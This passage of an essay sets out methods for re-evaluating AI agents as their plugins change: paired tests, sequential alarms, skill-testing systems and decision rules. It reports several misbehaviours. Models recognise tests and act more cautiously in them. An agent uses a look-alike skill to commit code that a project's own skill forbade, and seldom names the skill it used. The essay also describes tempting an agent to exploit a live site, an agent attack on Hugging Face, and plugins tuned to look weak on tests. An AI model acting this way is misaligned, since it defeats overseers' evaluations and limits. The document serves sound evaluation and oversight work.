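*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex run with a frontier model at $5 to $15. At that price, 1,450 runs would cost about $7,000 to $22,000, and the firm would have to pay that amount again for every new comparison.

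**Pairing** lowers the number. If the agent attempts the same tasks before and after the change, hard tasks are hard both times, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. When the two sets of results are about equally variable, the formula in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) simplifies to

$$SE_{\text{paired}} \approx SE_{\text{independent}} \times \sqrt{1 - \rho},$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of the difference and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results before and after. With a correlation of 0.5, the firm needs half as many runs, about 70 per condition for the large gain and 725 for the small one.

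For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose 12 of 100 tasks go from fail to pass and 4 go from pass to fail. The gain is 8 points, but 16 coin tosses would split 12 to 4 or more unevenly about 8% of the time, so the result isn't significant at the 5% level.

**Repeating the same task** raises the number of runs, because ten runs of one task tell the firm less about its work in general than one run of each of ten tasks. Statisticians express this as a design effect,

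$$1 + (m - 1)\,r,$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $r$ measures how alike the results for one task are. With ten runs per task and $r = 0.2$, the design effect is 2.8, so the firm would need 4,060 runs to learn as much as it would from 1,450 independent ones.

The penalty can be much larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each task 13 times and found design effects of 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, 13 runs provided hardly more information than one. *OpenGameEval* (2026) gave each model 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks, or 1,344 attempts per model, but the smallest difference it could reliably detect between a typical pair of models was 9.2 points. With the same number of independent attempts, it could have detected a difference of about 5.4 points at pass rates near 50%.

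However, this penalty applies only if the tasks are meant to represent a wider range of work. If the firm only wants to know whether its agent has changed on these particular tasks, repeating them works well. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much an agent's score on a whole benchmark varies from run to run and found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, about nine full runs per agent are enough to detect a difference of 2 points, and 36 to detect 1 point. The firm may therefore be confident that its agent has changed well before it can say how much the change matters for other work.

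### False alarms in weekly tests

Suppose the firm runs its test every week and investigates whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. If nothing changes all year and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%.$$

If the firm compares every week's result with the same baseline, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is somewhat lower, but an unrepresentative baseline could cause false alarms week after week. The firm could instead use a stricter significance level of about 0.1% for each test, which keeps the yearly risk below 5%. Each test would then need more than twice as many runs, and the firm would have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

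Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence in one running score. A simple version for detecting a rise from 34% to 50.5% works like this:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each pass, multiply the score by 0.505/0.34, or about 1.49. After each failure, multiply it by 0.495/0.66, or 0.75.
3. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the agent hasn't changed, the average multiplier is $0.34 \times 1.485 + 0.66 \times 0.75 = 1$, so the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The firm can check the score after every run, for as long as it likes, and the total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. If the pass rate has risen to 50.5%, the score reaches 20 after about 55 runs on average. That is fewer than 140 mainly because this version treats the 34% as exactly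 known. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes more general scores, called e-processes, that remain valid even if the evaluator chooses each new test based on earlier results.

The simple version reacts slowly to a late change because the score shrinks while the agent's capability stays the same. After 200 runs without a change, the score would typically be around 1/60,000, and the agent would need a long series of good results to bring it back up. A change detector solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The guarantee then applies to the average time between false alarms, which is at least 5,000 runs for an alarm level of 5,000, or almost a year at 100 runs a week.

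At that rate, the detector would detect a jump from 34% to 50.5% after roughly 150 runs, or a week and a half. A version tuned for a rise to 39% would need roughly 1,500 runs, or 15 weeks. By then, an agent with 20 plugins could easily have changed again. Repeated tests are therefore practical for detecting large gains, but for small ones the firm will usually learn more by running a paired evaluation when a new plugin appears in the inventory.

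### Models that recognize a test

An agent can recognize a fixed set of tasks more easily than a new one. Its memory may contain notes from last week's run, and its search tool may find the tasks online if they are public. The firm can reduce this problem by testing a copy of the agent and discarding whatever the copy stores, but the model may still recognize an artificial setting, such as a customer database with only ten customers.

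Evaluations seem to leave visible signs. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in its usage records were evaluations, although it couldn't confirm this. If a person can guess from a tool call and its context that it is part of an evaluation, the model probably can too.

If an agent always recognizes the test and behaves more cautiously in it, the scores are wrong, but the difference between two scores can still be informative. A change in how often the agent recognizes the test is a greater danger for monitoring. After an update, the agent might refuse more harmful requests in the test only because it got better at recognizing tests. As with the new reviewer in the interview study, this would look like a change in the agent's ordinary behavior.

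The firm can make its tests more realistic by building them from past jobs, with the original files and wording. It can also compare the test results with its usage records. If the agent asks for confirmation before deleting data in 95% of test runs but in only 60% of similar real jobs, the test is no longer a good guide to how the agent behaves on real jobs. This comparison works only for behavior that is common enough to appear in the usage records, so it can't reveal a dangerous capability that the agent hides in tests and has never had a reason to use.

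## A procedure for continuous reassessment

A firm that keeps an inventory and can run paired tests still needs rules about which changes to test, what to do with the results and how long to rely on them. The procedure below has seven steps. Most of them use tools or ideas that already exist, but nobody has tested the whole sequence. (The deployer is the company that runs the agent.)

| Step | Best placed to do it | What exists | What is still a proposal |
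|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the configuration | Deployer | Inventories, lock files, draft formats | One format for every harness |
| 2. Sort each change | Deployer | Risk tiers for tools | Sorting by what a plugin teaches |
| 3. Hold back high-risk changes | Deployer | Approval prompts, blocking hooks | Holding a plugin until test results arrive |
| 4. Test the plugin in paired runs | Marketplace or outside evaluator | Open-source tools for ordinary tasks | Routine tests for dangerous capabilities |
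| 5. Test it with the other plugins | Deployer | Research studies | Routine use |
| 6. Decide | Whoever approved the agent | Ordinary sign-off | Decision rules fixed before the test |
| 7. Set an expiry date | Whoever approved the agent | Similar rules in aviation | Expiry dates on AI evaluations |

Suppose the firm's copy of Codex has 20 plugins. An outside evaluator last tested the whole agent on 200 known security flaws in other companies' software, and it correctly identified 40% of them. The firm then gave the agent access to its live web server, but decided to withdraw that access if the score ever reached 55%, because an agent that is better at finding flaws can do more damage if an attacker takes control of it. Now an engineer asks the agent to check the firm's own code, and the agent finds a public skill for security analysis. (The scores and the limit are hypothetical, but the estimates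 of cost and time come from published studies.)

Several steps adapt remedies that Barez proposed for models that learn during deployment. In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he suggests logging what a model has learned and setting drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once the model moved too far from its evaluated state. Evaluators would also report a validity horizon, meaning how long their results should hold. He also suggests separating the parts of a system that encode safety behavior from the parts that learn, and giving regulators a real-time view of the system's behavior. Barez considers none of these remedies fully developed, and he had changing weights in mind, but some are easier to apply to plugins. For example, the firm can keep the agent's standing instructions in files that no plugin can edit.

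### Recording, sorting and holding back changes

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) extend the idea to agents, with fields for tools, permissions, autonomy, memory and the actions that need human approval. They described 13 open-source agents in this format, then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software correctly identified the type of every change. This was an easy test because every change was already in the record, and a real firm's record will lack any change that nobody wrote down.

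*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a description of a harness must include, such as the harness's exact version, the model in each role, the memory policy and any sandbox limits. Parts that nobody can observe must be declared explicitly, which for the firm would include every remote server. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a separate record for each run, listing the skills the agent could see and the ones it loaded. If the agent's behavior changed later, the firm could use those records to set aside skills that the agent had never loaded.

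The firm then sorts the change by asking two questions. The first is whether the plugin adds an affordance, such as permission to edit the customer database or send email. The second is whether it contains a method for work where someone has set a capability limit. The security skill adds no affordance, because it only needs to read code and run commands, which the agent can already do. But it does contain such a method, so it counts as high-risk. A firm that sorted changes by affordances alone would treat it like the slide-deck package. Dutta and Moharir's risk score has the same gap, because its six inputs include the agent's autonomy and its riskiest tool but nothing about what a plugin teaches the agent.

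*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes changes that could affect what an agent is allowed to do from changes that actually affect it. Sorting only has to find the changes that could matter, and the tests in steps 4 and 5 determine whether they do.

While the firm holds back the skill, the agent can keep working without it. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call, to block the agent's first attempt to read a particular skill. In their tests with Claude Code, the model switched to the intended skill in 96% of cases. Blocking at that point is usually early enough, because in 97% of the runs where the agent opened the unwanted skill first, it hadn't yet changed any files. The firm can install low-risk plugins immediately and enter them in the record.

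### How ACES tests a skill

Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, describe ACES (Agentic Continuous Evaluation of Skills), a system from NVIDIA that adds live tests to ordinary scanning. It works roughly like this:

1. The skill's author writes test cases. Each has a request, a reference answer and a list of things the agent should do along the way. Some cases are requests that the skill should not handle.
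2. For each case, ACES creates two fresh environments with the same model, task and supporting skills. Only one of them contains the skill under test.
3. The agent works on the task in both environments, and ACES converts the records into a common format.
4. Programs and language models score six aspects of each run: security, use of the skill, efficiency, accuracy, whether the agent achieved the goal, and whether it did what the author expected.
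5. The average difference between the two conditions is the "skill lift".

The team first scanned 145 skills from company repositories and public catalogs. A check against about 50 fixed rules passed 94.5% of them, and a language model that reviewed the documentation passed 86.2%. But the two methods ranked the skills very differently, with a correlation of only 0.14. Among the 62 skills that also had live test data, neither score predicted how much a skill helped (correlations of −0.02 and −0.03).

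The live tests produced 947 pairs of scores for 58 skills in four harnesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.533 without the skill to 0.746 with it. Part of that gain comes from credit for opening the skill, which an agent without the skill can't earn. On accuracy and goal achievement alone, the gain was 0.18. The overall score fell in 87 cases. The average gain ranged from 0.09 in Terminus-2 to 0.36 in OpenCode, with Codex at 0.13, although the mix of skills also differed between harnesses. The firm therefore shouldn't assume that a result from another harness applies to its own agent.

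Live tests can reveal faults that a static review misses. One public skill for removing secrets from transcripts passed all 11 static checks, but in a single live test it left a dummy access key in an intermediate file. The agent had removed the key only from the final version.

Kevin and colleagues haven't measured how well ACES's live graders agree with people. The tests cover what a skill's author thinks the skill is for, so someone who wrote a slide-deck skill would test slides and not data theft. ACES also counts a gain as good, but a gain on dangerous tasks is a warning. A safety evaluator could use the same machinery, but would need different tasks and would have to interpret gains on them as bad.

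Other tools do parts of the same job. *SkillTester* (2026) also compares paired runs and adds a separate set of security probes. The framework by Shaposhnikov and colleagues can generate tasks for almost any single skill, but its fully automatic mode discards skills that need an MCP server, a database or a running local service. A firm would therefore have to build much of the test for a database connector by hand.

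### Paired runs for the security skill

The firm can't look up how much the security skill will help. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 public security skills on 100 real flaws in the Linux kernel, using four models and 14,800 runs. The agents correctly identified the function, statement and type of flaw in 11.1% of runs. The rate varied from 3% to 15.75% between skills and from 5.5% to 20.2% between models. But the study has no runs without a skill, so it doesn't show how much any skill helped.

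*When Skills Don't Help* does include such runs, on hacking challenges, but the 95% range for the gain was −6.8 to +24.6 points. The firm couldn't tell from a result like that whether its own agent would stay within its 15-point margin. The seven cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench, from Li and colleagues, are also too few to show this.

The firm's evaluator therefore runs the 200 flaws again, with and without the new skill, and keeps the other 20 plugins in place both times. Kevin and colleagues give the number of runs as

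$$2NKCA = 2 \times 1 \times 1 \times 200 \times 1 = 400,$$

for $N$ skills, $K$ agents, $C$ cases and $A$ attempts at each case. Doing the same for all 21 plugins would take 8,400 runs, which is the main reason to sort changes first.

### Testing it with the other plugins

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) shows in a formal model that two skills that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. The 400 runs include the other plugins, but the agent has little reason to use them, so the firm still needs to check two things.

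The new skill may displace an existing one. Yan and colleagues estimate that nearly one in four skills installed in public repositories is installed alongside another that does the same job. Adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an unrelated skill, while the agents completed just as many tasks. In one run, a project's own skill for saving notes prohibited any change to the version history, but the agent used a similar skill instead and committed the work. When agents switched skills in this way, only 0.9% of their final replies named the skill they had used.

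Suppose the firm already has a code-review skill that forbids edits to the code under review, and the agent uses it in 90% of reviews. If adding the security skill lowered that to 70%, the evaluator would need about 60 runs with the security skill and 60 without it to detect the drop. The evaluator should also check whether the agent still leaves the code unedited, because a test of task completion alone would miss forbidden edits.

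**Chains of actions.** An agent that finds a flaw in the firm's code might try to exploit it on the live website. The evaluator writes scenarios that would tempt the agent to do this and runs them 60 times. If the agent never does it, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, according to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for turning test results into deployment decisions. The evaluator would also need to rerun four of the eight configurations in a pairwise plan for the firm's optional plugins.

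Crowding is probably not a problem yet. In a separate ACES experiment, average lift hardly changed between one visible skill and 20. With 50, the pass rate fell from 72.5% to 55%.

The whole test takes 400 + 120 + 60 = 580 runs. Yan and colleagues' experiments cost about a dollar a run, and Bhardwaj estimated $5 to $15 for complex tasks, so the test would cost roughly $600 to $8,700. The hacking challenges took 17 to 20 minutes each. At that speed, with 20 runs at a time, the test would finish in eight to ten hours.

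### What each result leads to

Srivastava allows five decisions: deploy the system, restrict it, escalate the question to someone with more authority, remediate a fault and retest, or stop. The firm should choose its thresholds before it sees any results. For the security skill, the 200 paired tasks might turn out like this:

| Newly passed / newly failed | Change in points (95% range) | Score with the skill (95% range) | Decision |
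|---|---|---|---|
| 29 / 21 | +4 (−3 to +11) | 44% (37% to 51%) | Deploy |
| 40 / 16 | +12 (+5 to +19) | 52% (45% to 59%) | Restrict |
| 58 / 8 | +25 (+18 to +32) | 65% (58% to 72%) | Escalate |
| 14 / 34 | −10 (−17 to −3) | 30% (24% to 36%) | Remediate |

The firm compares the agent's score, not the change from each plugin, with its 55% limit. Otherwise, ten plugins could each add a seemingly harmless two points and together take the agent past the limit. This check applies Barez's drift bound, measured from the last full evaluation. The change is still useful because it shows whether the new skill is responsible.

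With a score of 52%, the agent is probably below the limit, but the firm can't be sure. Distinguishing 52% from 55% would take about 1,070 tasks, so restricting the agent takes less work than continuing to test it. Srivastava sensibly adds that if the evidence on a serious risk is incomplete, a restriction has to block the route to harm with a control outside the model. Cutting the agent off from the web server while the skill is active would block that route, whereas letting only one employee use the skill would just reduce the scale of any damage.

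At 65%, the firm has already decided that the agent must lose its server access unless it gives up the skill. Someone senior should choose which one it keeps. If the firm discovered that the skill had been running for weeks, it should stop the skill before making that choice.

A good score doesn't make up for a failure in the other tests. If the agent attacked the live site even once in 60 runs, the firm would have to block that route, whatever the agent's results on the 200 flaws. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) gives the example of a system that scores 0.92, 0.95 and 0.88 on three qualities but 0.41 on factual accuracy. Its average is a respectable 0.79, which hides the low accuracy score. The overall ACES score has the same weakness, because greater efficiency can hide a fall in security.

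A decision also has to apply to work already under way. Shajari's design gives each version of an agent's permissions a number. If someone approves a trade under version 41 and the limits tighten in version 42 before the trade goes through, a final check rejects it. Shajari has tested this only with simulated trading.

### When the result expires

Gilda and Gilda want every evaluation score to carry an expiry date, after which the score counts as uncertain but not disproved. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a stricter rule in aviation. Under DO-330, a standard for software tools, approval lapses after certain changes unless the applicant shows that it still holds.

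If every update to every plugin cancelled every result, the firm would never finish testing. Srivastava suggests that evaluators declare in advance how much each result depends on each part of the configuration:

| Dependence on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Result invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

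"Review" means that a person confirms the result still holds. "Retest" means that the firm can rely on the result until a set deadline, but can't use it to justify giving the agent more access. The security score depends critically on the model and the security skill, so it becomes invalid when the firm moves to a new model generation, but a minor update to the slide-deck package doesn't affect it.

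This can make a result last much longer. If all 21 plugins mattered and each changed materially once every two years, the half-life of the result would be 24 days. If only four mattered, it would be 127 days. The firm might then set a limit of 90 days, the longest period in Srivastava's illustrative defaults for the highest-priority systems. The chance that none of the four had changed by then would be 61%.

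The longer half-life holds only if the firm chose the right four plugins. A slide-deck package that can write files could alter the agent's standing instructions, which would make it more than peripheral. Srivastava hasn't tested the scheme on real systems, and its default values are only illustrations. Still, writing down the triggers takes little effort, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, already has a place for them.

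### Who lacks the access they need

The firm can see its own plugins, but it probably has no specialists in dangerous capabilities. It also can test only the public version of the model. If that version refuses a test question, the firm can't tell whether the model could have answered it.

OpenAI has the specialists and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the EU's Code of Practice makes the developer responsible for retesting, but OpenAI doesn't have the firm's plugins. A marketplace has each plugin's files and can share one test result with thousands of users, but it can't see which other plugins those users have or what runs on a remote server.

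Outside evaluators have the expertise but need developers to invite them in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early cases of evaluators working inside a developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

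The chief executives of both companies have since promised to give evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and targeted investigations after material changes. Their proposal concerns what developers do with AI internally, so it wouldn't show what a customer has installed.

One way around this is to split the test, since ACES can test a skill alone or alongside a fixed set of others. A marketplace or outside evaluator could test the security skill alone, ideally on an OpenAI-supplied version of the model with fewer safeguards, and publish the result. The firm would then need to check the skill only in its own configuration. This would be cheaper for everyone, but the marketplace and the developer would have to cooperate, which neither is currently required to do.

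### Three simpler policies

| Policy | What happens to the security skill | Test runs a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plugins only | The agent can't install it | None, unless the firm tests plugins for the list | Approved plugins can change |
| Retesting every quarter | It runs for six or seven weeks, on average, before a test | 800 | Slow, and doesn't show which plugin caused a change |
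| Monitoring use alone | It runs until someone notices a problem | None | Misses abilities that nobody has used |
| The full procedure | It waits for a day or more | 3,480, if six plugins need the full test | Depends on correct sorting |

For most small firms, a short list of approved plugins with pinned versions is probably the best choice. It is cheap and prevents most unexpected changes to plugins that run on the firm's own machines. Someone still has to decide which plugins to approve, and the full procedure is a way to do that for the few that could be dangerous.

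Calendar retesting works better as a backup than as the main policy. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studied safety approvals in five simulated systems that adapt to their surroundings. After the same delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, depending on the system, so no single interval would suit every agent. But a scheduled test can catch a change that the inventory does not record, such as an unannounced model update.

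Monitoring is most useful for common behavior and for mistakes the firm can undo. It is less useful for the security skill, because the first sign of trouble might be an attack.

### Cost, delay and other objections

A small firm could fairly object to the cost of testing, which can reach $8,700 for one skill. The objection is less serious if a marketplace pays for the main test once and its users share the result. To limit costs, Kevin and colleagues scan after every change but run live tests only for release candidates, high-risk skills and cases where a reviewer asks for one. They also recommend repeating live tests on a schedule after model updates.

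The runs cause little delay because they can finish overnight, but writing good scenarios and finding a qualified evaluator could take weeks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the same trade-off for new models, where short evaluations lack depth and longer ones may delay a release. The firm can keep using its old configuration until testing is finished. It should install urgent security fixes immediately and test afterwards.

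A full configuration record is a privacy risk because it shows outsiders which systems the firm uses and where its defenses are weak. Dutta and Moharir's format stores fingerprints of prompts instead of the text, and lets a firm mark a field as unknown. The firm can also use its own machines to run tests based on past jobs, and share only the scores. Barez's idea of real-time access for regulators would be much more intrusive if it extended to customers' agents.

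Authors could also tune plugins to pass a test for dangerous capabilities by making a skill look weak on the published tasks. The best defense is to use tasks the author hasn't seen. Xue and colleagues used flaws made public in June 2026, and an evaluator could similarly build a fresh set every few months. New tasks would also help with Gilda and Gilda's worry that teams will rerun an old test just to renew its date.

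Tools that an agent writes for itself never pass through a marketplace, so nobody else will have tested them. Under Shajari's scheme, learned skills and stored memories count as changes to the agent, so earlier permissions don't automatically carry over. The harness could enforce this by treating any file that a later session can load as a new plugin.

Xue and colleagues demonstrated this risk with security skills. Their system rewrote five of the best ones based on flaws those skills had missed. On 100 new flaws, the share of fully correct answers rose from 6.05% to 11.20%. The system had the right answers to the flaws it learned from, which an agent at work usually doesn't, so the result probably overstates how fast an agent would improve unaided. Temporary scripts that an agent writes and discards during a task are too numerous to test, so the firm can only limit what they can access.

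### Where the procedure fails

The procedure starts when someone records a change, so it misses changes to a remote server whose operator improves a tool without announcing it. It also doesn't cover someone who runs an open-weight model at home with private skills. It doesn't help much if the model recognizes the tests and holds back, because both of the results being compared could then be too low.

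Sorting plugins by risk can also fail. SkillsBench found that a short skill about flood statistics raised a pass rate by nearly 67 points, which few people would have predicted. If a plugin causes a similar jump in a field where nobody has set a limit, the firm will install it as low-risk. A wider definition of high-risk would catch more such plugins, but each plugin classed as high-risk adds another 580 runs.

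The example is also fairly easy. Researchers regularly publish new software flaws along with the fixes, so an evaluator can collect 200 tasks with known answers. Laboratory biology has no comparable supply of tasks, and checking whether a plan would work can take weeks of experiments. A firm could follow all seven steps for a biology skill and still get a score that is a poor guide to the danger.
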